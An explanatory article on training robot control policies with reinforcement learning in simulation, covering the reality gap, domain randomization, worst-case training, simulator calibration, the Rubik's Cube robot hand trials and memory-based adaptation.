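# Training reinforcement learning policies in simulation for robustness, and why it is not enough for systems that keep learning

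## What is simulation training, and what is the reality gap?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually favours the actions that earned more reward. In simulation training, this happens inside a simulator, a program that imitates the real environment, and engineers then run the trained program on a real machine. Roboticists use the method most. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026), a review, describes training entirely in simulation as a widely used way to make walking controllers. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) lists transportation and recommender systems among the other fields that use simulation training. No simulator matches the real environment exactly, and engineers call the differences the reality gap.

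### One robot, step by step

*High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (Miller, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network in simulation to control Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. Fifty times a second, the network receives 48 numbers: the body's velocity and rotation, the direction of gravity, the speed and turn requested by the operator, the angle and speed of each of twelve joints, and the network's own previous output. It returns twelve numbers, each of which shifts the target angle of one joint. This rule for turning observations into actions is called the policy. A spring-like control law then converts the distance between each joint and its target into motor torque. The simulator computes where the robot ends up and calculates a reward, which increases for matching the commanded speed and decreases for slipping feet, hard footfalls or large torques.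 A run, or episode, lasts at most twenty seconds and ends sooner if the body or a leg hits the ground, or if the robot reaches the edge of the terrain.

The standard mathematical description is the Markov decision process (MDP):

$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, R, \gamma)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, meaning complete descriptions of the robot and its surroundings, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. The return is the sum of all rewards in a run, with later ones discounted by the factor $\gamma$, and training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return:

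$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and after 17 steps for 0.84, so discounting slightly favors policies that get the robot to the reward sooner. The learning algorithm runs the current policy many times and adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely.

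Spot's network never receives the full state. For instance, the 48 numbers don't include the friction under the feet, which affects what happens next. Strictly speaking, this makes the problem a partially observable MDP, in which the policy acts on observations that omit part of the state.

### Why train in a simulator

The mathematics doesn't require a simulator, so Spot could in principle learn in a car park, but there are practical obstacles. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) estimates that learning a stable two-legged gait takes tens of millions of interactions, which it equates with months of continuous operation. At Spot's fifty decisions a second, fifty million decisions would take about twelve days, so "months" may be an overestimate. But a robot that is learning to walk can't run for twelve days without stopping,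 because it falls, somebody has to pick it up, and its parts wear out. The disturbances that matter most for safety are also too rare for the robot to learn much from them.

A fall in a simulator does no damage, and many robots can train at once. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies for humanoid robots on a single graphics card, with thousands of simulated robots running in parallel, and deployed policies on two makes of real humanoid. The simulator also resets itself after every failure and computes the reward exactly. For example, the penalty for a slipping foot depends on the foot's speed against the ground at the moment of contact, which the simulator already computes. However, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), notes that simulated rewards may use collision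 data that no real sensor supplies, and that simulated resets may place objects at exact positions with preset velocities, which nobody can do on a real workbench.

Simulation makes failure safer as well as less expensive. The Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group (OATML) gives the example of a hot oven, which is dangerous to touch even in an unfamiliar room. An agent should learn about such common dangers in a simulator, where it is "OK to experience the danger", and then avoid them in places it has not seen.

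*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tested whether agents trained in a limited number of environments avoid catastrophes in new ones. The simplest agents moved on a five-by-five grid, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal cell and −1 for stepping into lava. After training on 1,000 such grids, a standard algorithm still steered into the lava on some new ones. Averaging nine separately trained networks reduced the number of catastrophes, and so did a classifier that blocked actions it rated as catastrophic. In CoinRun, a jumping game, averaging five agents made no significant difference. A jump into lava there takes several steps and the agent cannot steer in mid-air, so it makes the mistake well before it is punished. When training had covered only ten levels, disagreement among the five agents helped predict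 a fall one step ahead, and could serve as a signal to call a human.

These agents failed even though the new levels followed the same rules and came from the same random generator as the training levels, so a reality gap did not cause the failures. Kenton and colleagues also switched learning off before the test, so their results describe agents that do not change after training.

### Where the simulator and the world differ

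Aljalbout and colleagues define the reality gap as a difference between two decision processes, one simulated and one real. For the dynamics, they take the states and actions that occur in reality and average the distance between the simulator's prediction and what actually follows:

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{M}_{\text{real}}}\left[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\right]$$

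$D$ stands for any measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A matching formula compares simulated with real sensor readings. They keep both apart from the performance gap $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$, the change in a single policy's return between the two environments. What an operator loses is a different quantity again, the transfer loss:

$$L(\pi_{\text{sim}}) = \max_{\pi} J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi_{\text{sim}})$$

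Transfer loss is the difference in reward between the best policy for the real environment and the simulation-trained policy, with both measured in the real environment. A robot that walks equally slowly in simulation and in reality has a performance gap of zero, but its transfer loss is large if the best policy would walk much faster.

Training can make a small gap matter a great deal, because an algorithm that maximizes simulated return tends to steer the policy toward situations that the simulator gets wrong in the robot's favour. The survey warns that a policy can score very well in simulation by exploiting such errors.

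The causes of the reality gap are mostly mundane. The battery, for example, affects the robot's dynamics. Motor torque scales with voltage, which drops under load and varies with the temperature and age of the cells. Simulators rarely model any of this, so a real robot that accelerates hard may get less torque than the simulated one did.

Contact with the ground is harder to get right. Mainstream rigid-body simulators do not let one body penetrate another, so a simulated foot never sinks. Kamohara, Wu and colleagues (2026) wanted a humanoid to walk on sand, where feet sink and slip. In *GM-Loco*, they replaced the usual contact model with one in which each small patch of the sole meets more resisting force the deeper it sinks.

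The reality gap also affects sensing. In *Beyond Binary* (2026), a study of robot hands, the simulator gave unreliable estimates of shear, the sideways part of the contact at the fingertips. The researchers therefore removed shear from the policy's input both in simulation and on the hardware, which meant giving up usable information. Cameras have a similar problem with rendering. Many fast simulators draw the scene through an ideal pinhole, without lens flare or rolling-shutter distortion, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that what a network learns from such images transfers poorly.

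Delay is easy to overlook because simulated time usually stops while the policy computes, whereas a real arm keeps moving. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a delay of about 40 milliseconds between sensing and action on its robot. The policies ran smoothly at that delay, although training had not varied it. Increasing the network's computing time from about 5 milliseconds to 60 made the robot jitter and sharply reduced its performance. In *Homeward* (2026), frozen policies for a robot arm lost 15 to 48 percentage points when they acted on observations a quarter of a second old. A policy acting on old observations plans from a position the arm has already left, so the arm repeats motion it has already made.

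Simulated motors also differ from real ones. A simulated actuator typically delivers the commanded torque at once, whereas real gears have friction and play. In *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026) measured how far a geared joint strayed from its simulated path. The average error was 0.049 radians, or nearly three degrees, with the factory controller, and 0.0026 radians with a controller designed to make the motor imitate the simulated one. This method corrects the hardware to match the simulator, which is the reverse of the usual approach.

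### Wrong numbers and missing physics

Liu, in *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of lecture notes, divides these errors by what it would take to fix them. A simulator computes the next state as

$$x_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}(x_t, u_t, e)$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the action, and $e$ a list of parameters such as mass, friction and delay. In a parametric mismatch the function has the right form and some number in $e$ is wrong. In a non-parametric mismatch the function omits an effect altogether, and no choice of $e$ will put it back.

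The work on Spot contains an example of each. Miller and colleagues recorded the real robot's movements and searched for values of eight joint friction and motor limit parameters that made simulated runs statistically similar to the recordings. Retraining with the fitted values raised the robot's top speed from 3.8 to 5.2 metres per second, compared with 1.6 for the controller that ships with Spot. The real legs still swung forward more slowly than the simulated ones, because the simulator left out the limit on how much power the robot can distribute among its motors, a limit that a search over friction and torque cannot find.

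Domain randomization, the standard remedy, trains a policy across many versions of the simulator, with properties such as friction drawn at random. It usually varies $e$ and leaves $f_{\text{sim}}$ unchanged, which limits how much it can do. *MILD* (2026), on two-legged walking over soft surfaces, discusses earlier work that randomized a simulator's spring-and-damper contact model. Some settings of that model partly imitate soft ground, but they are still a poor approximation of a foot sinking in. Randomization can cover a missing effect once someone adds its physics to the simulator. After Kamohara and colleagues modeled sand in their simulator, they could vary its strength as a coefficient.

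### Three meanings of "robust"

Engineers who call a policy robust usually mean that it copes with variation within a known range. For example, Miller and colleagues sampled the static friction of the ground between 0.3 and 1.0, added or removed up to 2.5 kilograms of body mass, and pushed the simulated robot at random. This kind of robustness is a high average return over the range, $\mathbb{E}_{e\sim p(e)}[J(\pi; e)]$, where $p(e)$ is the distribution of training conditions. Engineers can measure it by testing the policy on new conditions drawn from the same distribution.

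Robustness to conditions that nobody foresaw is much harder to measure, because a planned test can include only conditions that someone thought of. *Terrain-Grounded Imagination* (2026) describes a humanoid whose policy learned to walk inside a learned model of how the robot responds to terrain. The real robot then crossed two stacked mattresses, a surface that was absent from training and that the model cannot represent. A policy can therefore sometimes handle an effect that its training model leaves out. The result is modest, though, since soft ground raised the policy's fall rate in simulation and the mattresses were a condition that someone had thought to test. It can also be unclear whether a trial went beyond the training conditions at all. Spot stayed upright on plexiglass covered with soap and water, but that surface was outside its training range only if the friction was below 0.3.

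An opponent who searches for a policy's weaknesses chooses the conditions instead of leaving them to chance. Suppose a walking policy fails under one shove in ten thousand, a push to the left at the instant when the robot's left feet are in the air. Random shoves will barely lower the policy's average return, but an opponent who can watch the robot and try repeatedly will find that shove and then use it every time. The relevant measure is then the worst return the opponent can cause, $\min_{e} J(\pi; e)$ over all conditions $e$ within their power, and a high average return gives no useful lower bound on it.

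### What changes after deployment

All of these tests also assume that the deployed policy will be the same as the one tested. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview, distinguishes between a running agent's internal state $z_t$, which changes with every new observation, and its policy parameters $\theta_t$, the network's weights, which a learning algorithm may keep updating more slowly.

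The Spot policy is frozen, meaning its weights no longer change, and it responds to the current readings and its own last output. The humanoid on sand also has a frozen policy, but one with memory. The network uses a short history of joint and body readings to infer how firm the ground is, and the robot adjusts the height and rhythm of its steps. It may behave differently on beach sand than on basalt, but the rule that turns a history of readings into an action stays the same.

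Other systems keep changing their weights. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) studies how such a system can train first where failure is harmless, for example in a simulator, and then keep adapting where failure is dangerous. The agent uses its earlier experience to estimate risk and chooses plans that avoid potentially catastrophic actions. Researchers use the term "continual learning" when the learning has no planned end.

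With a frozen policy, with or without memory, a test in simulation examines the very weights that will make the decisions in deployment. One may doubt the simulator, or the choice of test conditions, but the object under test is the right one. With a system that keeps learning, the test examines only the starting weights $\theta_0$. After $n$ updates the machine runs on

$$\theta_n = \mathcal{A}(\theta_{n-1}, d_n)$$

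where $\mathcal{A}$ is the learning algorithm and $d_n$ the latest batch of real experience. Those weights depend on data that did not exist when the test took place, and a perfect simulator of the robot's body would not change that. What, then, does a good result for $\theta_0$ say about $\theta_n$?

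## How does simulation training make a policy robust?

The robustness of the starting weights $\theta_0$ comes from the conditions simulated during training. Engineers can vary those conditions, or measure the real machine and make the simulator resemble it. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend doing both, first reducing the reality gap as far as possible and then training the policy to cope with what remains.

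### Domain randomization

Domain randomization adds one step to ordinary reinforcement learning. Before each episode, the simulator draws its parameters $e$ from a distribution $p(e)$ that the engineers have chosen. The policy runs for one episode with those parameters, and the learning algorithm updates the weights from the rewards. Over many episodes, training maximizes the average return $\mathbb{E}_{e \sim p(e)}[J(\pi; e)]$.

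The policy does not receive $e$ as an input, so a single set of weights has to work on every floor the simulator can produce. This is mathematically the same as training in one larger environment whose hidden state includes $e$, so existing algorithms work without modification.

Some of the earliest applications dealt with images. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to find an object on a table from a single webcam picture. They used supervised learning, with the object's true position as the label, and a separate program moved the robot. Every training picture had a new arrangement of up to ten distracting objects, new lights and a slightly shifted camera. The renderer painted each surface in a random flat colour, gradient or checkerboard, so the pictures did not look like a real room. The hypothesis was that,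 with enough variation in training, the network would treat real pictures as one more variation.

On 480 real photographs, the detectors were off by about 1.5 centimetres on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 in simulation. A robot using two of them picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Variation in the training images helped most when it matched something in the test. When training left out distracting objects, the error on real photographs containing them rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres, whereas leaving out random image noise made almost no difference. Accuracy also got much worse with fewer than 1,000 random textures.

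Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, applied the idea to the simulator's physics. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a target, with a reward of 0 when the puck was there and −1 at every other step. At the start of each episode, the simulator drew random values for 95 parameters. The mass of each arm segment ranged from a quarter to four times its default, the damping of each joint from 0.2 to 20 times its default, and the puck's friction from 0.1 to 5. Sensor noise and the time between actions also changed from step to step. Training used about 100 million steps, which took eight hours on a cluster and would have taken a real arm about 46 days.

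The resulting policy succeeded in 89% of 28 trials on the real arm, while a policy trained without randomization failed in all ten of its trials. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of randomization, because only the successful network had a memory of recent steps. The effect was still large between two networks without memory, where the one trained with randomization succeeded in 67% of 12 trials and the other failed in all ten.

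Peng and colleagues then held parameters fixed, one kind at a time, and retrained the policy. Success on the real arm fell to 64% with fixed segment masses, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed time between actions and 25% without sensor noise. With 12 to 27 trials each, the exact order is uncertain, but varying the timing and adding noise seem to have mattered more than varying the segment masses. An engineer who thinks of friction and mass first could easily leave out timing and noise.

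The designer also chooses the shape of $p(e)$. Peng and colleagues drew friction between 0.1 and 5 on a logarithmic scale, so half of the draws fell below about 0.71. A uniform distribution over the same range would have put only 12% of them there. Reporting only the range would therefore hide a fourfold difference in how often the policy trained on slippery pucks.

Randomization also makes learning noisier, since a poor return may come from a bad action or from a difficult draw of the simulator's parameters. Peng and colleagues dealt with this by training two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward those actions will bring. Only the critic received the true parameters, so it could predict a lower return when, for example, friction made the task harder, and the actor was not penalized for the difference. This works because the robot needs only the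 actor after training. However, the critic can be used only in simulation, since nobody can supply the true values of all 95 parameters for a real arm.

### Ranges that widen by themselves

Choosing dozens of ranges by hand is slow, and the usual way to find out whether they are right is to try the policy on the robot, adjust the ranges and train again. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice. Their project at OpenAI used a five-fingered robot hand, and their algorithm, automatic domain randomization, works as follows:

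1. Every range starts as a single point. For the physics, this is the value calibrated on the real robot.
2. In some episodes, the algorithm picks one parameter at random and sets it to the lower or upper end of its current range. It draws all the others from within their ranges.
3. It records how many successes the policy achieves in that episode and files the number under that end of that range.
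4. Once it has collected enough results for one end, it averages them. If the average is above a high threshold, the end moves outward by a fixed step, and if it is below a low threshold, the end moves inward.
5. In the remaining episodes, the algorithm draws every parameter from within its current range, simply to produce training data.

The ranges therefore grow only as fast as the policy learns to handle their edges. Akkaya and colleagues track the growth with a quantity they call entropy, the average logarithm of the widths of the $d$ ranges:

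$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log\left(\phi_i^{H} - \phi_i^{L}\right)$$

Here $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$ are the lower and upper ends of the range for parameter $i$. By the end of training, the simulated cube measured anywhere from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres across, and gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, far beyond the variation a robot would meet on Earth. The unrealistic values are there to add variety. Akkaya and colleagues hypothesize that a network with memory, trained in more environments than it can memorize, will learn to work out which one it is in.

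They first tested the method on a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target orientations, up to 50 in a row. They trained one policy with manually chosen ranges and another with automatic ones, for the same time and with the same settings. In simulation the two policies scored almost equally, at 42.5 and 40.5. On the real hand, over ten trials each, the policy trained with manual ranges averaged 2.7 and the one trained with automatic ranges averaged 13.3. The simulated test drew its conditions from the manual ranges, and its scores did not show that one policy would do much worse than the other on the robot.

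### The Rubik's Cube trials

In the main test, a standard solving program worked out the sequence of moves and the network controlled the fingers to carry them out. Each trial started from a solved cube that the hand had to scramble, which is as hard as solving it and easier to set up. The full sequence took 43 steps, made up of 26 face rotations and 17 flips of the whole cube. A trial ended early if the hand dropped the cube or spent 128 seconds on one step. Akkaya and colleagues ran every policy ten times.

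| Training | Source of face angles | Average steps completed | Reached half | Completed all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

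The best policy trained for roughly 13,000 years of simulated time, and its ranges were about 1.8 times as wide, on average, as those of the two-week policy. It also used far more computing, so the table cannot separate the effect of wider ranges from that of longer training. An intermediate version, with ranges only about 1% narrower than the best policy's, completed 17.8 steps on average. For these two versions, either the extra training mattered more than the extra width, or ten trials are too few to tell them apart.

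The case for randomizing the images is clearer. When trained without randomized images, the camera network misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality, which makes it useless. Randomizing the images reduced the error in reality to 7.8 degrees, though it raised the error in simulation to 6.5 degrees.

OpenAI's announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), started a public quarrel. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, called it misleading. According to Design News' *Rubik's Cube-Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community*, he objected mainly that the hand relied on an existing algorithm to solve the puzzle, and he also pointed to the 20% success rate. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, replied by complaining of "bad faith criticism", according to The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's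 Cube one-handed*, which also quotes Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University. Lipton found the research interesting but objected to "weapons-grade press releases".

The complaint about the solving algorithm concerns the wording of the announcement, which did name the algorithm. The complaint has little bearing on robustness, because the hard part was manipulating the cube with the fingers. Dmitry Berenson, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, said in MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube* that rotating the cube's faces is much harder than turning a whole cube in the hand. The 20% figure is also harsh, since hardly any scrambled cube needs as many as 26 quarter turns.

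The sensors are a more serious problem, because the success rates of 60% and 20% in OpenAI's announcement both came from a cube that transmitted its own face angles by Bluetooth. With cameras alone, the rates were 20% and 0%. Two successes in ten are also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The team showed that the hand could keep working in a rubber glove, with some fingers tied together, or while someone poked the cube with a toy giraffe, but did not count successes under these disturbances. The trials therefore establish that training in simulation alone can produce a very difficult skill on a real hand, but they give much weaker evidence of how reliable that skill is. Less than two years later, Oitzman (2021), in *OpenAI abandons robotics research*, reported that the company had ended its robotics work.

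### Average case and worst case

Both forms of domain randomization described so far train for a good average, and a good average can hide a bad failure. Suppose a robot can learn one of two gaits. The fast gait earns a return of 100 on high-friction floors and 20 on low-friction floors, where it often slips. The careful gait earns 70 and 60. If 10% of the training floors have low friction, the averages are

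$$0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 20 = 92 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9 \times 70 + 0.1 \times 60 = 69$$

and training picks the fast gait. Let $q$ be the share of low-friction floors. The two gaits tie when

$$100(1-q) + 20q = 70(1-q) + 60q$$

which gives $q = 3/7$, or about 43%. Above that share, the same algorithm with the same reward picks the careful gait.

Worst-case training scores each policy by its return in the condition that suits it least. The fast gait then scores 20 and the careful gait 60, whatever the share of slippery floors. The standard formulation is the robust Markov decision process, which replaces the single transition function $T$ with a set $\mathcal{U}$ of transition functions that the designer considers possible:

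$$\max_{\pi} \min_{T \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi; T)$$

In the most common version, the worst case can be different at every state and action. The value of a state, meaning the best return the policy can secure from there on, then satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{T \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')\right]$$

This is the usual equation for the value of a state, with a minimum added. It is more pessimistic than sampling one slippery floor per episode, because the friction can drop during the episode under whichever foot is about to land.

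One compromise between training for the average and training for the worst case is to train only on the episodes with the lowest returns. With 10% slippery floors, the worst fifth of the fast gait's episodes is half 20s and half 100s, which averages 60. The careful gait's worst fifth averages 65, so training picks the careful gait. Scoring only the worst fifth has the same effect here as raising the share of slippery floors from 10% to 50%. Another compromise, distributionally robust training, maximizes the average return under the least favourable of a set of probability distributions. If the designer is sure only that the share of slippery floors is between 5% and 30%, the least favourable distribution has 30% slippery floors. The fast gait then averages 76 and the careful gait 67, so training picks the fast gait.

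The designer still has to guess under all of these rules. Averaging requires a range and weights, while worst-case training needs no weights but depends even more on the range. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains only high-friction floors, worst-case training selects the fast gait. If the designer adds wet ice, on which both gaits fall immediately and earn nothing, both have a worst case of zero, so worst-case training ranks them equally.

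Finding the minimum is also hard. A simulator with 95 parameters has far too many combinations to test, and disturbances can change at every step. In 2017, Pinto and colleagues proposed training a second agent to do the searching, a method called robust adversarial reinforcement learning. As Aljalbout and colleagues describe it, this adversary learns to apply disturbances that destabilize the main agent's policy. The adversary's reward is the negative of the main agent's:

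$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, d_t)\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \quad d_t \sim \nu(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

Here $d_t$ is a disturbance, such as a force on a foot, and $\nu$ is the adversary's policy. The main agent and the adversary take turns training against each other, with one policy held fixed while the other learns.

The designer has to limit the adversary's strength, because no gait survives an unlimited force, and this limit plays the same role as the range. The adversary is also a learned policy, so it may miss the worst disturbance. A main agent that earns 60 against it could still earn less against a better adversary, which matters when real opponents attack a finished policy. In late 2017, Peng and colleagues noted that researchers had shown such methods to work only for transfer between simulators. Akkaya and colleagues later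 borrowed part of the idea for the robot hand. They used networks with random weights, instead of a trained adversary, to produce disturbances that stood in for physical effects missing from the simulator.

### Fitting the simulator to the machine

Measurement can replace some of the guessing. In system identification, engineers record the real robot, replay the same actions in the simulator, and search for the parameters that bring the two motions closest together:

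$$\hat{e} = \arg\min_{e} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\lVert s_t^{\text{sim}}(e) - s_t^{\text{real}} \right\rVert^2$$

Miller and colleagues similarly fitted Spot's motors by comparing statistics of the simulated and real motions. Akkaya and colleagues fitted the joints of the robot hand, but found that adjusting parameters was not enough, because the two outer joints of a real finger bent one after the other while those in the simulator bent together. The team added an extra tendon and pulleys to the simulated fingers before fitting the parameters. Although the project is known for randomization, it started from a carefully measured hand, and the calibration improved performance significantly.

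A recording may also fit several explanations. If a leg swings slowly, it may be heavier than the simulator assumes or its motor may be weaker, and engineers cannot tell which from one slow swing. They therefore try to record motions that would look different under each explanation. The lecture notes *Sim2Real Robot Learning* describe a method that chooses the robot's movements to maximize Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the recording depends on the unknown parameters.

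Where the simulator lacks an effect altogether, a learned correction can supply it. The corrected simulator predicts

$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}(s_t, a_t, \hat{e}) + g_w(s_t, a_t)$$

where $g_w$ is a network trained on the differences between simulated and real motion. Aljalbout and colleagues cite a drone simulator in which such a network adds the air forces of high-speed flight that a standard propeller model misses. Other projects leave the simulator alone and correct the actions, with a network that converts each simulated command into the real command that produces the intended movement. In either case the network has learned only from motions that somebody recorded, and outside them its corrections are extrapolation.

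Real-to-sim methods go further and build the whole simulated scene from real data. Software reconstructs the shapes in a room from photographs at several angles, and can then render the room from new viewpoints. A robot can practise in a copy of the kitchen where it will work. Physical behaviour is harder to copy than appearance. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that it is hard for software to infer how parts of a scene move if nobody moved them during the recording, so a cupboard that stayed shut may become a solid block in the simulator.

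Finally, engineers can put real data directly into training. In its simplest form, this means minimizing a weighted sum of two errors,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}(\theta) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}(\theta)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the real examples count. The simulator supplies quantity and the real examples pull the policy toward what cameras and motors actually do. Aljalbout and colleagues report that this benefits robots that work from camera images. They also describe a method that uses a small amount of real data to find simulated steps that contradict reality, and makes the policy learn less from them. All of this can take place before deployment, and the finished policy can still be frozen.

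### The cost of wide ranges

The main objection to wide ranges is that they make a policy over-cautious, so that a robot trained on ice will shuffle across a dry floor. The reasoning is sound. If the designer assumed 50% slippery floors and the real site is always dry, the robot uses the careful gait and scores 70 where 100 was possible, a transfer loss of 30. If the designer assumed 10% and the site is always wet, the loss is larger, at 40, because the robot scores 20 where 60 was possible.

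However, the experiments mostly show that wide ranges make learning slower or less stable, which is a separate problem from a policy that learns well but moves too timidly. Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch at four fixed widths, and training took longer as the ranges widened. They suspect that on a hard enough task, the policy would never succeed often enough to learn anything. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* also warns that heavy randomization can destabilize training.

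On real hardware, the block-turning results even suggest the opposite. As the automatic ranges widened over one training run, the average number of completed steps on the robot rose from 1.4 to 3.2 and then to 13.3, although the policies trained on wider ranges had also trained for longer. But these tests were unlikely to detect caution, because they counted completed steps under generous time limits, and a slow, careful hand could score just as well as a fast one. A proper test would compare the policy's speed or energy use with that of the best policy for that particular robot, but the best policy is rarely known. Spot's gain in speed after retraining with fitted motor values is only indirect evidence, because the engineers had corrected the values, so the gain does not show what narrower ranges alone would have done.

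One reply to the objection is to let the ranges adapt during training. Automatic widening handles the learning problem well. In simulation, policies trained with it reached good performance much faster than policies trained with any of the four fixed widths. Two other methods adjust the distribution during training. *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) concentrates on the settings where the policy's behavior differs most from its behavior in a reference simulator. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) widens the distribution as far as it can while keeping the policy's success rate above a set level.

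Adapting training to the policy's progress can still produce an over-cautious policy, because these procedures don't take the real site into account. Suppose automatic widening starts on dry floors, where the policy learns the fast gait, and its low threshold is 40. At the slippery end the fast gait earns 20, which is below the threshold, so the range shrinks back and the policy may never practise enough on wet floors to find the careful gait. If the policy happens to find it, the careful gait earns 60 and the range can stay wide. The result depends on the threshold and on luck in learning, not on whether the policy will be used in a dry warehouse or on a wet dock.

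Fitting the ranges to real data answers the objection more directly. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018), Chebotar and colleagues alternate between training in simulation and running the policy a few times on the real robot. After each round, they shift the distribution of parameters so that simulated runs look more like the real ones. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a related method that estimates the ranges from recordings made in advance, without running the new policy. The ranges then cover what the measurements leave uncertain, and training need not include floors that the site does not have.

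How well such a range works depends on how representative the recordings are, and a close fit can go out of date. Akkaya and colleagues retested an older block-turning policy, trained with carefully hand-tuned ranges, on their robot. Its weights had not changed, but its average fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0. They presume this was because the hand and its surroundings had changed since the first test.

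The objection also depends on the policy using one gait for all floors. A policy with memory could estimate the friction from its first few steps, then walk fast on dry floors and carefully on wet ones. If 10% of floors are slippery, it would average 96, minus whatever it loses while estimating the friction. Either gait alone would average less than 96.

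## How far can a policy adapt without further training?

A frozen policy can adjust its gait to the ground if its input includes a record of recent events. This is memory-based adaptation, and the humanoid on sand was one example. Some engineers feed the network its most recent observations and actions directly. Others use a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers from one step to the next and updates them with every new observation. OpenAI used one for its robot hand.

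The record is useful because the same action has different results in different conditions. A foot that slides further than usual after an ordinary push is evidence of low friction. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, proved a lower bound on the loss of a policy that ignores such evidence. Suppose two environments look identical at some moment, one action is better by at least $\delta$ in the first, and another action is better by at least $\delta$ in the second. A policy that picks the first action with probability $p$ loses at least $(1-p)\delta$ in the first environment and $p\delta$ in the second, so it loses at least $\delta/2$ in one of them, however long it trains.

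In the earlier example of the fast and the careful gait, the wrong choice lost 30 points on a dry floor and 40 on a wet one. A robot that must choose a gait before sensing the floor can minimize its worst expected loss by choosing the fast gait with probability 3/7. It then loses about 17 points on average on either floor.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) presents a well-known system of this kind for the A1, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot made by Unitree. Feeding the history straight into the walking policy led to unnatural gaits and poor performance in simulation, so the system uses a teacher-student method instead. A teacher network receives information that only a simulator can supply, and a student network learns to reproduce the teacher's output from what a real robot can measure.

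In the first phase, the simulator gives the teacher 17 numbers $e_t$ that describe the conditions: the load and its position, the strength of each of the twelve motors, the friction and the local height of the terrain. The teacher compresses them into eight numbers $z_t$, and the walking policy receives these together with the robot's state $x_t$ and its previous action:

$$z_t = \mu(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, z_t)$$

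Reinforcement learning trains $\mu$ and $\pi$ together, so the eight numbers come to hold whatever the policy needs to know about the conditions. In the second phase, the student $\phi$ learns to estimate them from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

$$\hat{z}_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\, a_{t-50:t-1})$$

This is supervised learning, because the simulator can compute the correct $z_t$ at every moment. A student trained only on recordings of the teacher's smooth walking would have no examples of a robot about to fall. Kumar and colleagues therefore let the simulated robot walk using the student's own estimates, which are useless at first, and trained the student on the stumbles that followed. On the real robot, the walking policy runs 100 times a second and uses the student's latest estimate, which updates ten times a second.

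The system estimates eight abstract numbers rather than the actual friction and load, even though the simulator provides those values for training. Half a second of walking may not be enough to tell a heavy load from weak motors, but the policy doesn't need to tell them apart if the right response is the same. In simulated tests, the version with eight abstract numbers succeeded in 73.5% of episodes, against 56.5% for a version that estimated the physical values.

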